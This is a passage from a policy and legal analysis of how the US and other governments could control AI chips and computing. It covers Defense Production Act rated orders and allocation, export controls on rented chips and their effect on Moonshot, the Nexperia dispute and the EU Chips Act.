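The letter restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones, but it still came closer to controlling domestic AI development than any action a president could take based on where a chip was made. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would shut out Anthropic's own researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A similar letter about a model still in training could immediately take much of a developer's technical staff off the project. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments.

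## Powers over chips already in the country

IEEPA gives the president little power over a chip that an American company owns outright. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives him much more, because it applies to American companies even when no foreigner is involved. In a shortage, he could use it to put the military's computing ahead of everyone else's, and probably to divert chips from a training run for a while, but he could not use it to get more chips from Taiwan.

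### Whether the Act is in force

The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. The last long renewal, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, ran out on September 30, 2025, and the Act lapsed for about six weeks. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) calls the lapse significant for defense suppliers because the military lost its power to put its own orders first. Congress revived the Act in November 2025 and extended it again in December, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A stopgap spending law in September 2026 changed the expiry date in the U.S. Code to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, though those votes were about funding the whole government.

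Another short extension of the DPA is likely. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reports that negotiators are working on a funding package lasting into late March, and recent stopgaps have also extended the DPA. But the talks have stalled over the war in Iran, so a second lapse is possible.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version, and the bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January. It would let the president use the priority and allocation powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, whereas he now needs no declaration. It would also limit any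 control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the Act that do not expire. One covers voluntary agreements between companies, and another shields a company from liability for obeying an order.

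### Rated orders

Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may make companies accept and perform contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before all their other work. These contracts are called rated orders. The president has delegated this power to six agencies, and the Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) quotes the full definition of "national defense," which is broad enough to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

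Rated orders are either DO or DX. Under the federal purchasing rule on *Priorities and Allocations*, all DO orders rank equally and come before any unrated order. DX orders, which the government reserves for a few programs of the highest priority, come before DO orders. The regulation, as reproduced by the customs reference site CustomsMobile, requires the buyer to state that the order is "certified for national defense use".

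A company that normally sells the product or service must accept the order, deliver on time even if other customers have to wait, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. It can decline if the buyer won't accept its usual terms. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Most rated orders are routine. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, mainly for weapons and parts. During the pandemic the government used them to get masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients. In 2022 President Biden used the Act to give baby-formula makers priority for ingredients. Mehra, a law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, thinks that went beyond the statute, since parents could buy other brands. Presidents have stretched "national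 defense" this far without a court stopping them.

### Allocation

Allocation is a stronger power. The government can decide how companies use scarce materials, services and facilities, even if it isn't buying anything from them. eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, the official online text of the regulations, describes three kinds of order:

- A set-aside makes a company hold back capacity for rated orders that are still to come.
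- A directive makes it do something or stop doing something, such as diverting a facility from one purpose to another.
- An allotment fixes the most that anyone may use for a particular purpose.

A company must comply, and it can't charge more or impose new terms because of the order.

The regulations let Commerce use allocation only as a last resort, when rated orders would fall short or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Commerce must first write a plan setting out the objective, the companies affected, the share of capacity it wants, the dates and the likely harm to the civilian market. It must spread the burden equitably, so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of its civilian business.

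To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, Commerce must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. The president must approve that finding.

In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used allocation to stop exporters from shipping scarce masks and gloves abroad without permission. This was an exception to the Institute for Law & AI's largely accurate statement that no government has used allocation since the Cold War. Allocation could also keep AI chips already in American warehouses from leaving the country.

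### Money for production

Title III of the Act lets the president pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. No company has to take the money. For purchases and subsidies, he must first determine that the product is essential to national defense and that industry won't supply it in time without help. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall normally requires an act of Congress, but he can waive that limit and several other conditions in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

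In March 2023 President Biden made such a determination for printed circuit boards and advanced packaging, finding that domestic capacity was inadequate for defense. These are two of the steps for which American chips most often go abroad. The administration set aside about $50 million, and the Defense Department later gave roughly $40 million to Calumet Electronics, a circuit-board maker in Michigan. These sums can support a supplier of military electronics but are far too small to build a rival to TSMC's CoWoS lines.

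The current administration has used Title III mostly for minerals and energy. Its October 2026 spending on fuel also covers storage and transport at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the president waived statutory requirements to speed this up. An oil-industry adviser told CBS News that refineries need months to restart units. Chip factories take years, so Title III money spent after a chip shortage begins would mainly help with later shortages.

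The fund could grow. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and that the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. The largest items the report names are chemicals, minerals and munitions. The money can go to companies in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, which the Act counts as domestic sources, unlike Taiwan and South Korea.

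### Information demands and the AI reporting dispute

Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Commerce mostly uses this power to survey industries the military depends on. Newsroom America lists a new survey, from November 2026, of about 500 manufacturers that use or make 3D-printed parts. The last such survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI instead used the power to require developers to keep reporting on the training, security and safety testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners to report computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the detailed rules or any court had ruled on them.

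Mehra argues that the order was unlawful. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support national defense, and she thinks general worries about fraud, bias and misuse have too little to do with either. She cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War, and suggests that judges might apply the major questions doctrine. The Institute for Law & AI considers the main objections legally dubious, including the claim that the Act is only about production. But it concedes that open-ended reporting was unusual, because earlier surveys had each covered a single point in time.

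The tariff ruling has since helped Mehra's side a little, because three justices refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. Under the statute's text, though, safety tests for cyberattack or bioweapon abilities have a fairly obvious link to defense. An order limited to those tests would probably have survived, while one justified by job losses would not.

The dispute hardly matters in a chip shortage, because a one-time survey asking companies how many AI chips they own, where the chips are and how they are being used is close to what Section 705 was written for. Mehra herself lists protecting the supply of AI hardware among the lawful uses of the Act. A revived reporting rule with the old threshold would also miss many models. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the models the company released in 2026 fell below that threshold.

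### Voluntary agreements

Competitors who meet to divide up a scarce product normally risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a defense if the government sponsors the agreement and they stay within its terms. The sponsoring agency consults the companies, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Participation is voluntary. Shipping companies have long had such agreements for moving military cargo, and medical suppliers signed one in 2020.

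In a chip shortage, cloud companies could use an agreement to pool spare parts or lend each other capacity. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers might also agree to pause or pace the growth of training runs. A shortage would make that easier to negotiate because no developer could grow quickly, but the developer with the most chips would have the least reason to sign.

### Working through a shortage

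Suppose chip imports halve for a year in which the country's computing capacity was expected to grow 2.5-fold. Capacity would rise from a base of 100 to 175 instead of 250. The country would still have more capacity than before, but 30 percent less than planned. Suppose also that the Defense Department then wants to use 40,000 chips for six months.

In one scenario, a cloud company has 200,000 chips in American data centers and rents 180,000 of them to one AI developer. The department places a DO-rated order for computing time on 40,000 chips. The cloud company has to accept because it sells that service, and if it has no spare chips, it has to displace other customers. The rules don't specify which ones. If it takes all 40,000 chips from the developer, a training run planned for 90 days on 180,000 chips would take about 116 days on the remaining 140,000.

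The developer would have little recourse. The Act protects the cloud company from liability for breaking the rental contract to obey a rated order. The developer could ask the government for compensation, but *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923) is a precedent against this. In that case, the government took a steel mill's whole output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract as a result. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the customer nothing.

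A cloud company seems to have only a weak argument that the Act doesn't cover computing time. The Act's definition of "facilities" includes almost any building and services relating to its use, and "services" includes work needed for national defense programs. The better protection is practical, since the department pays for what it orders and large cloud companies want its business.

Now suppose the department needs another 100,000 chips, and the remaining ones belong to developers that train on their own hardware and don't rent it out. These developers can reject a rated order for computing because they don't sell that service, so Commerce would have to use allocation. It would write a plan, explain why rated orders weren't enough, and send each developer a directive to divert some of its chips to defense work for a fixed period. If five developers own a million suitable chips between them,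 an equitable share would be 10 percent of each developer's chips, so one with 150,000 would divert 15,000.

This order would probably end up in court, where the developer could argue, among other things, that Commerce skipped the finding about the civilian market. The government might answer that the finding is required only for a "material" and that it is allocating a facility. That answer is risky because chips are plainly materials, and the president could easily sign the finding instead.

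The developer could also argue that the government is seizing its property. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. An order looks more like requisition the longer it lasts and the more of a data center it takes. An order that takes ten percent of a data center for six months looks much more like allocation.

The government might owe compensation even for a lawful order. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved compensation for the temporary use of the plant and for its lost customers. That case is a good guide if the military runs its own work on a developer's chips. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is a better guide if the government only orders the developer to stop training. The government had closed gold mines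 in 1942 so that the miners would dig more useful metals instead, and the Court held that it owed the mine owners nothing.

The hardest order to defend would be one that used the chip shortage to control AI itself. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Commerce could allocate chips only to developers that meet its safety requirements, or order the others to use their machines for something else, though the institute calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. After the tariff ruling, at least three justices would want much clearer authorization from Congress before letting Commerce use a production statute as a licensing system. An order to free up chips for a defined military need would be much easier to defend, even though it may stop the same training run.

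These powers only reallocate chips, so the orders would give the military the use of 140,000 chips by taking them from other users. The cloud company can pass a rating on to Nvidia in California, which would have to send its next available processors to the rated customer, but the rating has no legal force abroad. No DPA order can make TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea produce more dies or memory stacks. TSMC's American subsidiary would have to obey, but a rated die from Arizona may still need packaging in Taiwan. The United States has arrangements with some allies, including South Korea since 2023, to support each other's defense orders. These depend on the goodwill of the foreign government and its companies, which may have shortages of their own.

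### The threat to use the Act on Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the DPA against an AI developer over the terms of use for a finished model. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he might use the DPA to compel it, or label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defense work.

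Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as a danger to national security but its product as essential to it. When the deadline passed, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The department did not use the DPA. Anthropic sued in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

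The DPA theory therefore never reached a judge. Its prospects would have depended on what the order required. Anthropic already sold Claude to the department, so a rated order for more of the same service on the same terms would have been hard to refuse. But the department objected to those terms, and a company can reject a rated order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. The allocation rules also seem to assume that a company's existing terms continue. An order to retrain Claude without its restrictions would have been weaker still, because Anthropic didn't sell such a model to anyone. The company could also have argued that forcing it to write a different model violated its freedom of speech.

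The threat still had some force, because fighting it would have taken months and a company that wilfully disobeys an order risks prosecution if the order turns out to be valid.

### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations and certain other devices after proclaiming a war or national emergency. These other devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951, when it worried that Soviet bombers might steer by American signals.

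A processor running at two gigahertz gives off weak stray radiation in that range, so a data center arguably meets half of the definition. The other half requires a device to be usable for navigation, and a server rack's emissions are too faint for a pilot to find a city by. The government could argue that a computer helps people navigate by running mapping software, but that reading would cover nearly every phone and laptop in the country, and a court would be very reluctant to accept it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the section could conceivably apply to data centers but is unlikely to be used on them.

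A neighboring provision, Section 606(d), covers wire communications and applies only during a war or the threat of one. The president could probably use it to close the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. That would cut off the developer's customers, but a training run inside a single building could continue.

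## Export controls and other governments' powers

American export controls can restrict what a factory in Taiwan sells, although the Defense Production Act has no force there. A seller may need a US licence to ship a chip from a Taiwanese foundry to a Malaysian data center, even if the chip never enters the United States. Other governments hold similar powers over chipmaking machines, memory and packaging. In 2025 the Dutch government tried to keep control of a maker of very cheap chips. China responded by blocking exports of the chips, and car plants in North America ran short of them within weeks.

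### How American law follows a chip abroad

A foreign sale needs American permission only if the goods are "subject to" US export regulations and that sale requires a licence. Many goods that are subject to the regulations don't need a licence for a given sale, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Commerce Department's rules on which goods are covered. The regulations always apply to anything located in the United States or made there. They can also apply to a foreign-made item because of its parts or the tools used to make it.

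For parts, the test is a percentage:

US share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished item × 100

American export rules apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran. ArentFox Schiff's *De minimis Calculations* explains that only parts that would need a licence for that destination count. Suppose a $400,000 server built in Taiwan contains $60,000 of American parts that would need a licence for either Iran or Malaysia. The share is 15 percent, so the parts bring the server under the rules if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Malaysia. Some goods have no minimum share, so a single American chip is enough to bring certain chipmaking machines under the rules if they are going to China.

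The foreign direct product rule applies to goods because of the tools used to make them, rather than the parts they contain. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, it can apply to goods with no American content if they were made directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology.

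A Malaysian cloud company might buy an AI chip that a Taiwanese company designed and TSMC made and packaged in Taiwan. The chip has no American parts, so the percentage test doesn't cover it. But TSMC etches and inspects its wafers with machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Those machines are products of American technology, and the rule counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies to any destination, so Commerce has jurisdiction over the chip before it leaves the factory and keeps it even if the chip is put in a Taiwanese server.

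Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the buyer:

| Who gets the Taiwanese-made chip | American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A French cloud company with European customers | No |
| The same company, renting large numbers of chips to a Chinese developer | Yes, since November 2026 |
| A French subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A Malaysian cloud company | Yes, since November 2026 |
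| An American company's data center in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, but the supplier must report the shipment |
| A data center in China | Yes, and Commerce normally refuses |

No foundry makes advanced chips in volume without American machines, so the rule covers practically every AI chip in the world. A French developer can buy Nvidia chips freely today because Commerce has chosen not to require a licence for France, and Commerce could change that by issuing a rule, without a declared emergency. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 countries and limits on how much computing power many others could receive. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote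 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the administration kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule.

Chip designers outside the United States also depend on American permission. Since November, a foundry or packager has needed a licence to ship certain AI chips anywhere unless the US Commerce Department has approved or authorized the designer. Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries can qualify as authorized, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers can't and will face immediate disruption unless Commerce has already approved them individually.

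These US export rules work because TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and customers, and the Commerce Department can cut off all three. A Taiwanese court would not enforce the rules for the US government.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

For several years Chinese developers rented time on advanced chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Commerce's rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, targets these rentals.

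The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based or have a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the speed measure that the chip tariff also uses. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. That is very few by frontier standards, since at 40 percent utilization they would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between connected sites.

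The controls also apply to chips already in place. If a data center in Thailand bought its processors lawfully and later starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit, Commerce treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators that were already providing such services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centers who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data center won't answer, Commerce presumes that the supplier knew of any violation. The one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content.

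The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because Commerce sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt.

Commerce's legal authority to control rented computing is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether Commerce has authority for every part of the rule. The June order to Anthropic had already raised the same doubt, because Commerce's past advice treated remote use as outside its controls. Congress has still not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Commerce supported.

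Commerce has a better case than it had against Anthropic, because the rule mostly controls physical chips. Blocking chip shipments to a data center with a forbidden use is ordinary export control. For chips already there, the government can point out that its regulations have long counted a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. Its position is weakest on past conduct, where Commerce now says that its ban on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company has, since 2023, covered some data centers that mainly serve such a company. Many operators evidently read the ban differently, and Commerce is inviting them to report themselves.

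### What the rule has done to Moonshot

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is unusually exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an unnamed person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing. That person thought Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing in Europe. But the rule also applies to European data centers, so moving there helps only if the operator gets a licence or stays under the limit.

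Insiders made these forecasts within weeks of the rule, and Chinese developers were also slowing down because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation of their models. The Business Times reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed a planned November release partly for that reason, though the new rule could delay the model further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly hurts the refinement of existing models in the near term, while the loss of rented chips hurts the large initial training runs for new flagship models. If he is right, the main effect of the rule will not appear until 2027.

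Moonshot's earlier success, sometimes cited as proof that chip controls don't work, is weak evidence because the company may not have been short of good chips. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 processors and had more computing in Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows what a Chinese developer can do with access to American chips.

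### China as a dependent buyer

China is in a harder position than the United States because it depends on foreign factories for the best chips and a rival government controls their sale. Even the case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and slower chips are available only for shipments from the United States, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026). An identical chip sent directly from Taiwan still faces refusal.

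China also restricts purchases. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering some Nvidia chips and told state-funded data centers to use Chinese ones. In January 2026 Gibson Dunn cited reports that officials were discouraging purchases of the newly permitted chips or stopping them at the border, and H200 imports now need case-by-case approval. China is accepting less computing power now to reduce its dependence on foreign chips later. Huawei's chips and software will improve faster if Chinese developers have to use them, and the US government can't stop a supplier in Shenzhen from selling to those developers.

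How much computing power China gives up depends partly on how well its own chips perform. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI processor in 2025, performs roughly 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a total processing performance of about 12,500. That is nearly four-fifths of the figure for Nvidia's H200 and about a third of that for its Blackwell B200. The planned successor, the 950 series, would perform 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a total processing performance of only 8,000, though with better links between chips. Huawei compensates for slower processors by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs and has about 1.7 times the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-processor Blackwell rack, but it needs more than five times as many processors and roughly four times the electricity.

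China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is the more serious limit. SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres is only about 7 percent of the world's output at the newer 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Huawei also got many of its dies from TSMC, which had taken the orders from another Chinese company without knowing their destination. After this became public in 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set stricter customer checks for foundries and packagers. Memory is scarce too, because Commerce began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including memory made in South Korea, in December 2024.

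Peak speed is also a poor guide to whether thousands of processors can work together for months. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 and returned to Nvidia's after repeated failures. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described an earlier sign of scarcity in mid-2025, when Moonshot had to admit to users that its popular new model was very slow.

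Chinese chips can also be subject to American law. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using chips of Chinese design or manufacture, including Huawei's Ascends, "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. SMIC's factories use American machines, so the foreign direct product rule can apply to what they make. The warning has little effect inside China, where Beijing threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry it out. It matters more to buyers elsewhere, such as a bank in Dubai or a university in Brazil choosing between Nvidia and Huawei.

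China has also copied the American practice of applying export controls to goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent by value of certain Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese export licence, and that it would review applications for uses in advanced chips and chipmaking machines case by case. The following month it suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with Washington. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets and other parts of chipmaking machines, so a rule like this could eventually slow the factories that supply American developers.

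### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

Taiwan can require permits for exports of strategic goods, which include advanced chips. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers for which exporters need a permit. Three months later it used the same power against South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it out of the capital. Taiwan announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, mostly chips, would need approval, but suspended the measure two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. The episode shows that Taiwan will consider using chips as leverage, at least against a small customer. Using them against the United States would be far riskier, since Taiwan relies on American weapons and has negotiated favorable terms for its chips.

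A more practical concern for American developers is how much technology Taiwan lets TSMC take abroad. The government can refuse large foreign investments on security grounds, and taking certain core chip technologies out of Taiwan without permission can be a crime. Officials long expected TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, but in late 2025 they described a stricter standard of two generations. With 2-nanometre chips in production in Taiwan, a strict count would allow the 5-nanometre generation abroad, which includes the 4-nanometre chips TSMC makes in Arizona. TSMC would have to wait to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona until it had moved past 2 nanometres in Taiwan.

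The Taiwanese government wants to keep research and skilled jobs at home, and many Taiwanese also believe other countries will defend the island more readily if they can't do without its chip factories. But Gibson Dunn reports that U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States and has threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent.

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its EUV machines to China. Japan added less advanced lithography machines and other equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added the same equipment in September 2024. US law gave both countries a reason to act. Any American content can bring this equipment under US jurisdiction if it is meant for an advanced Chinese factory, unless the exporting country has its own export controls on it. By adopting its own control, the Dutch government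 took over decisions that the US Commerce Department would otherwise have made.

Those controls are aimed at China, but the Dutch and Japanese governments could apply them elsewhere. If the Dutch government refused to license parts and servicing for TSMC, the factories on which American developers depend would gradually deteriorate. It is hard to see why the Dutch would do that, short of a complete break with Washington.

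South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, but Washington controls where much of it can go. The December 2024 rule brought this memory under the foreign direct product rule, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. SK Hynix therefore needs an American licence to send HBM from Korea to China. Seoul can also require permits for strategic exports, and it protects memory designs and production methods as national core technologies, which companies may need approval to transfer abroad. So far it has used these powers mostly to stop know-how leaking to Chinese competitors, not to ration memory among customers.

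### The Nexperia case

Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. It is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, and sends most of them to a plant in Dongguan in southern China for packaging. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia several years ago.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister took control of major decisions at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. No minister had used it this way before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions, such as moving equipment or intellectual property out of the country, while ordinary production continued. The government feared that Europe would lose important technology. It also cited "serious governance shortcomings", according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech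 and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. Separately, Nexperia executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. The court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

On October 4 China banned exports of finished Nexperia chips. Carmakers use hundreds of these chips in each vehicle, in parts such as window motors and brakes, and had assumed that such cheap chips would always be available. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and other manufacturers warned that they might have to do the same. Nexperia's Dutch management then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan after a dispute over payment, which made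 the shortage harder to end.

China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. The court's measures stayed in force and Wingtech is still shut out, although Cybernews describes the suspension as returning control of Nexperia to China. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the company remains split along national lines even though the shortage has eased.

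The two halves are now fighting in the courts of both countries. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) reports that a Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets in September 2026. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain. It also won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech denies the allegations and is claiming $8 billion from the Dutch government.

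The court-appointed managers have proposed splitting Nexperia, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese business and outside investors taking a majority of the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation in a filing quoted in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

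The most useful lesson for AI chips is that losing the packaging stage alone can stop deliveries. The Dutch government could control Nexperia's headquarters, but it couldn't make a packaging plant in Dongguan ship anything, so deliveries stopped even though Europe still had the wafers. An American president would face the same difficulty if Taiwan refused to return a die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan.

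AI chips differ in other respects, so the speed of the recovery is poor evidence of how quickly an AI chip dispute would end. China doesn't package Nvidia's processors for American customers, so it couldn't impose the same ban on them. Nexperia's customers could use replacements after testing them, but nobody can replace TSMC in a few months. An AI developer that misses a delivery still has its existing chips, whereas a carmaker can't ship a car that is missing a part.

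### The EU's crisis powers

The European Union didn't use its emergency powers over chip shortages for Nexperia. Under the EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, the Council, which represents national governments, can declare a crisis if the European Commission proposes it. The Council can do so only when a serious disruption in the chip supply chain leads to a shortage that seriously harms critical sectors, such as energy, transport, health, defense and digital infrastructure. A declaration lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

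The Commission could then demand information from chip companies about their production capacity and stocks, and buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to. It could also issue priority-rated orders, which require a factory to make crisis-relevant products ahead of its other work. These orders bind only factories that have accepted a special status under the Act or agreed to such orders in return for public money. They therefore apply to far fewer companies than the similar American rated orders, which do not require a company's consent.

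None of this would have fixed the Nexperia shortage, because Europe wasn't short of wafers and the Commission can't give orders to a packaging plant in Dongguan. The Council appears never to have declared a chip crisis.

The powers would do even less for a European AI developer cut off from Taiwan. No factory in Europe makes frontier AI dies in volume. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is designed for processes between 28 and 12 nanometres, which are several generations too old. A priority order could get chips for power stations or ambulances, but not Blackwell chips. The EU could also restrict exports of scarce goods under an older regulation, as it did with masks in 2020 and vaccines in 2021. That would keep AI chips already in Europe from leaving, much as the Defense Production Act could in the United States.

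In September 2025 all 27 member states called for a stronger version of the Act, and the Commission opened a consultation on a revision that month. The carmakers' shortage began a few weeks later and added a practical reason to find out in advance which cheap parts come from a single plant. The 2023 powers apply until a revised law takes effect.

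## Whether building factories at home reduces the risk

American factories can't yet make a complete frontier AI chip. TSMC's plant in Phoenix produces processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell, but as of December 2026 the memory still comes from Asia. New packaging and memory plants should fill some of the gaps from about 2028. Until then, the Phoenix plant gives AI developers very little protection. Even with a much larger American industry, they would run short of chips in a long blockade.

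### What works and what companies have only announced

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 as a $12 billion project, and the plan has since grown to $265 billion. When the company broke ground on its fifth factory there on December 4, President Trump put the total at $365 billion. According to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment*, TSMC later confirmed that the total was still $265 billion, because the "new" $100 billion was the same sum it had announced in July.

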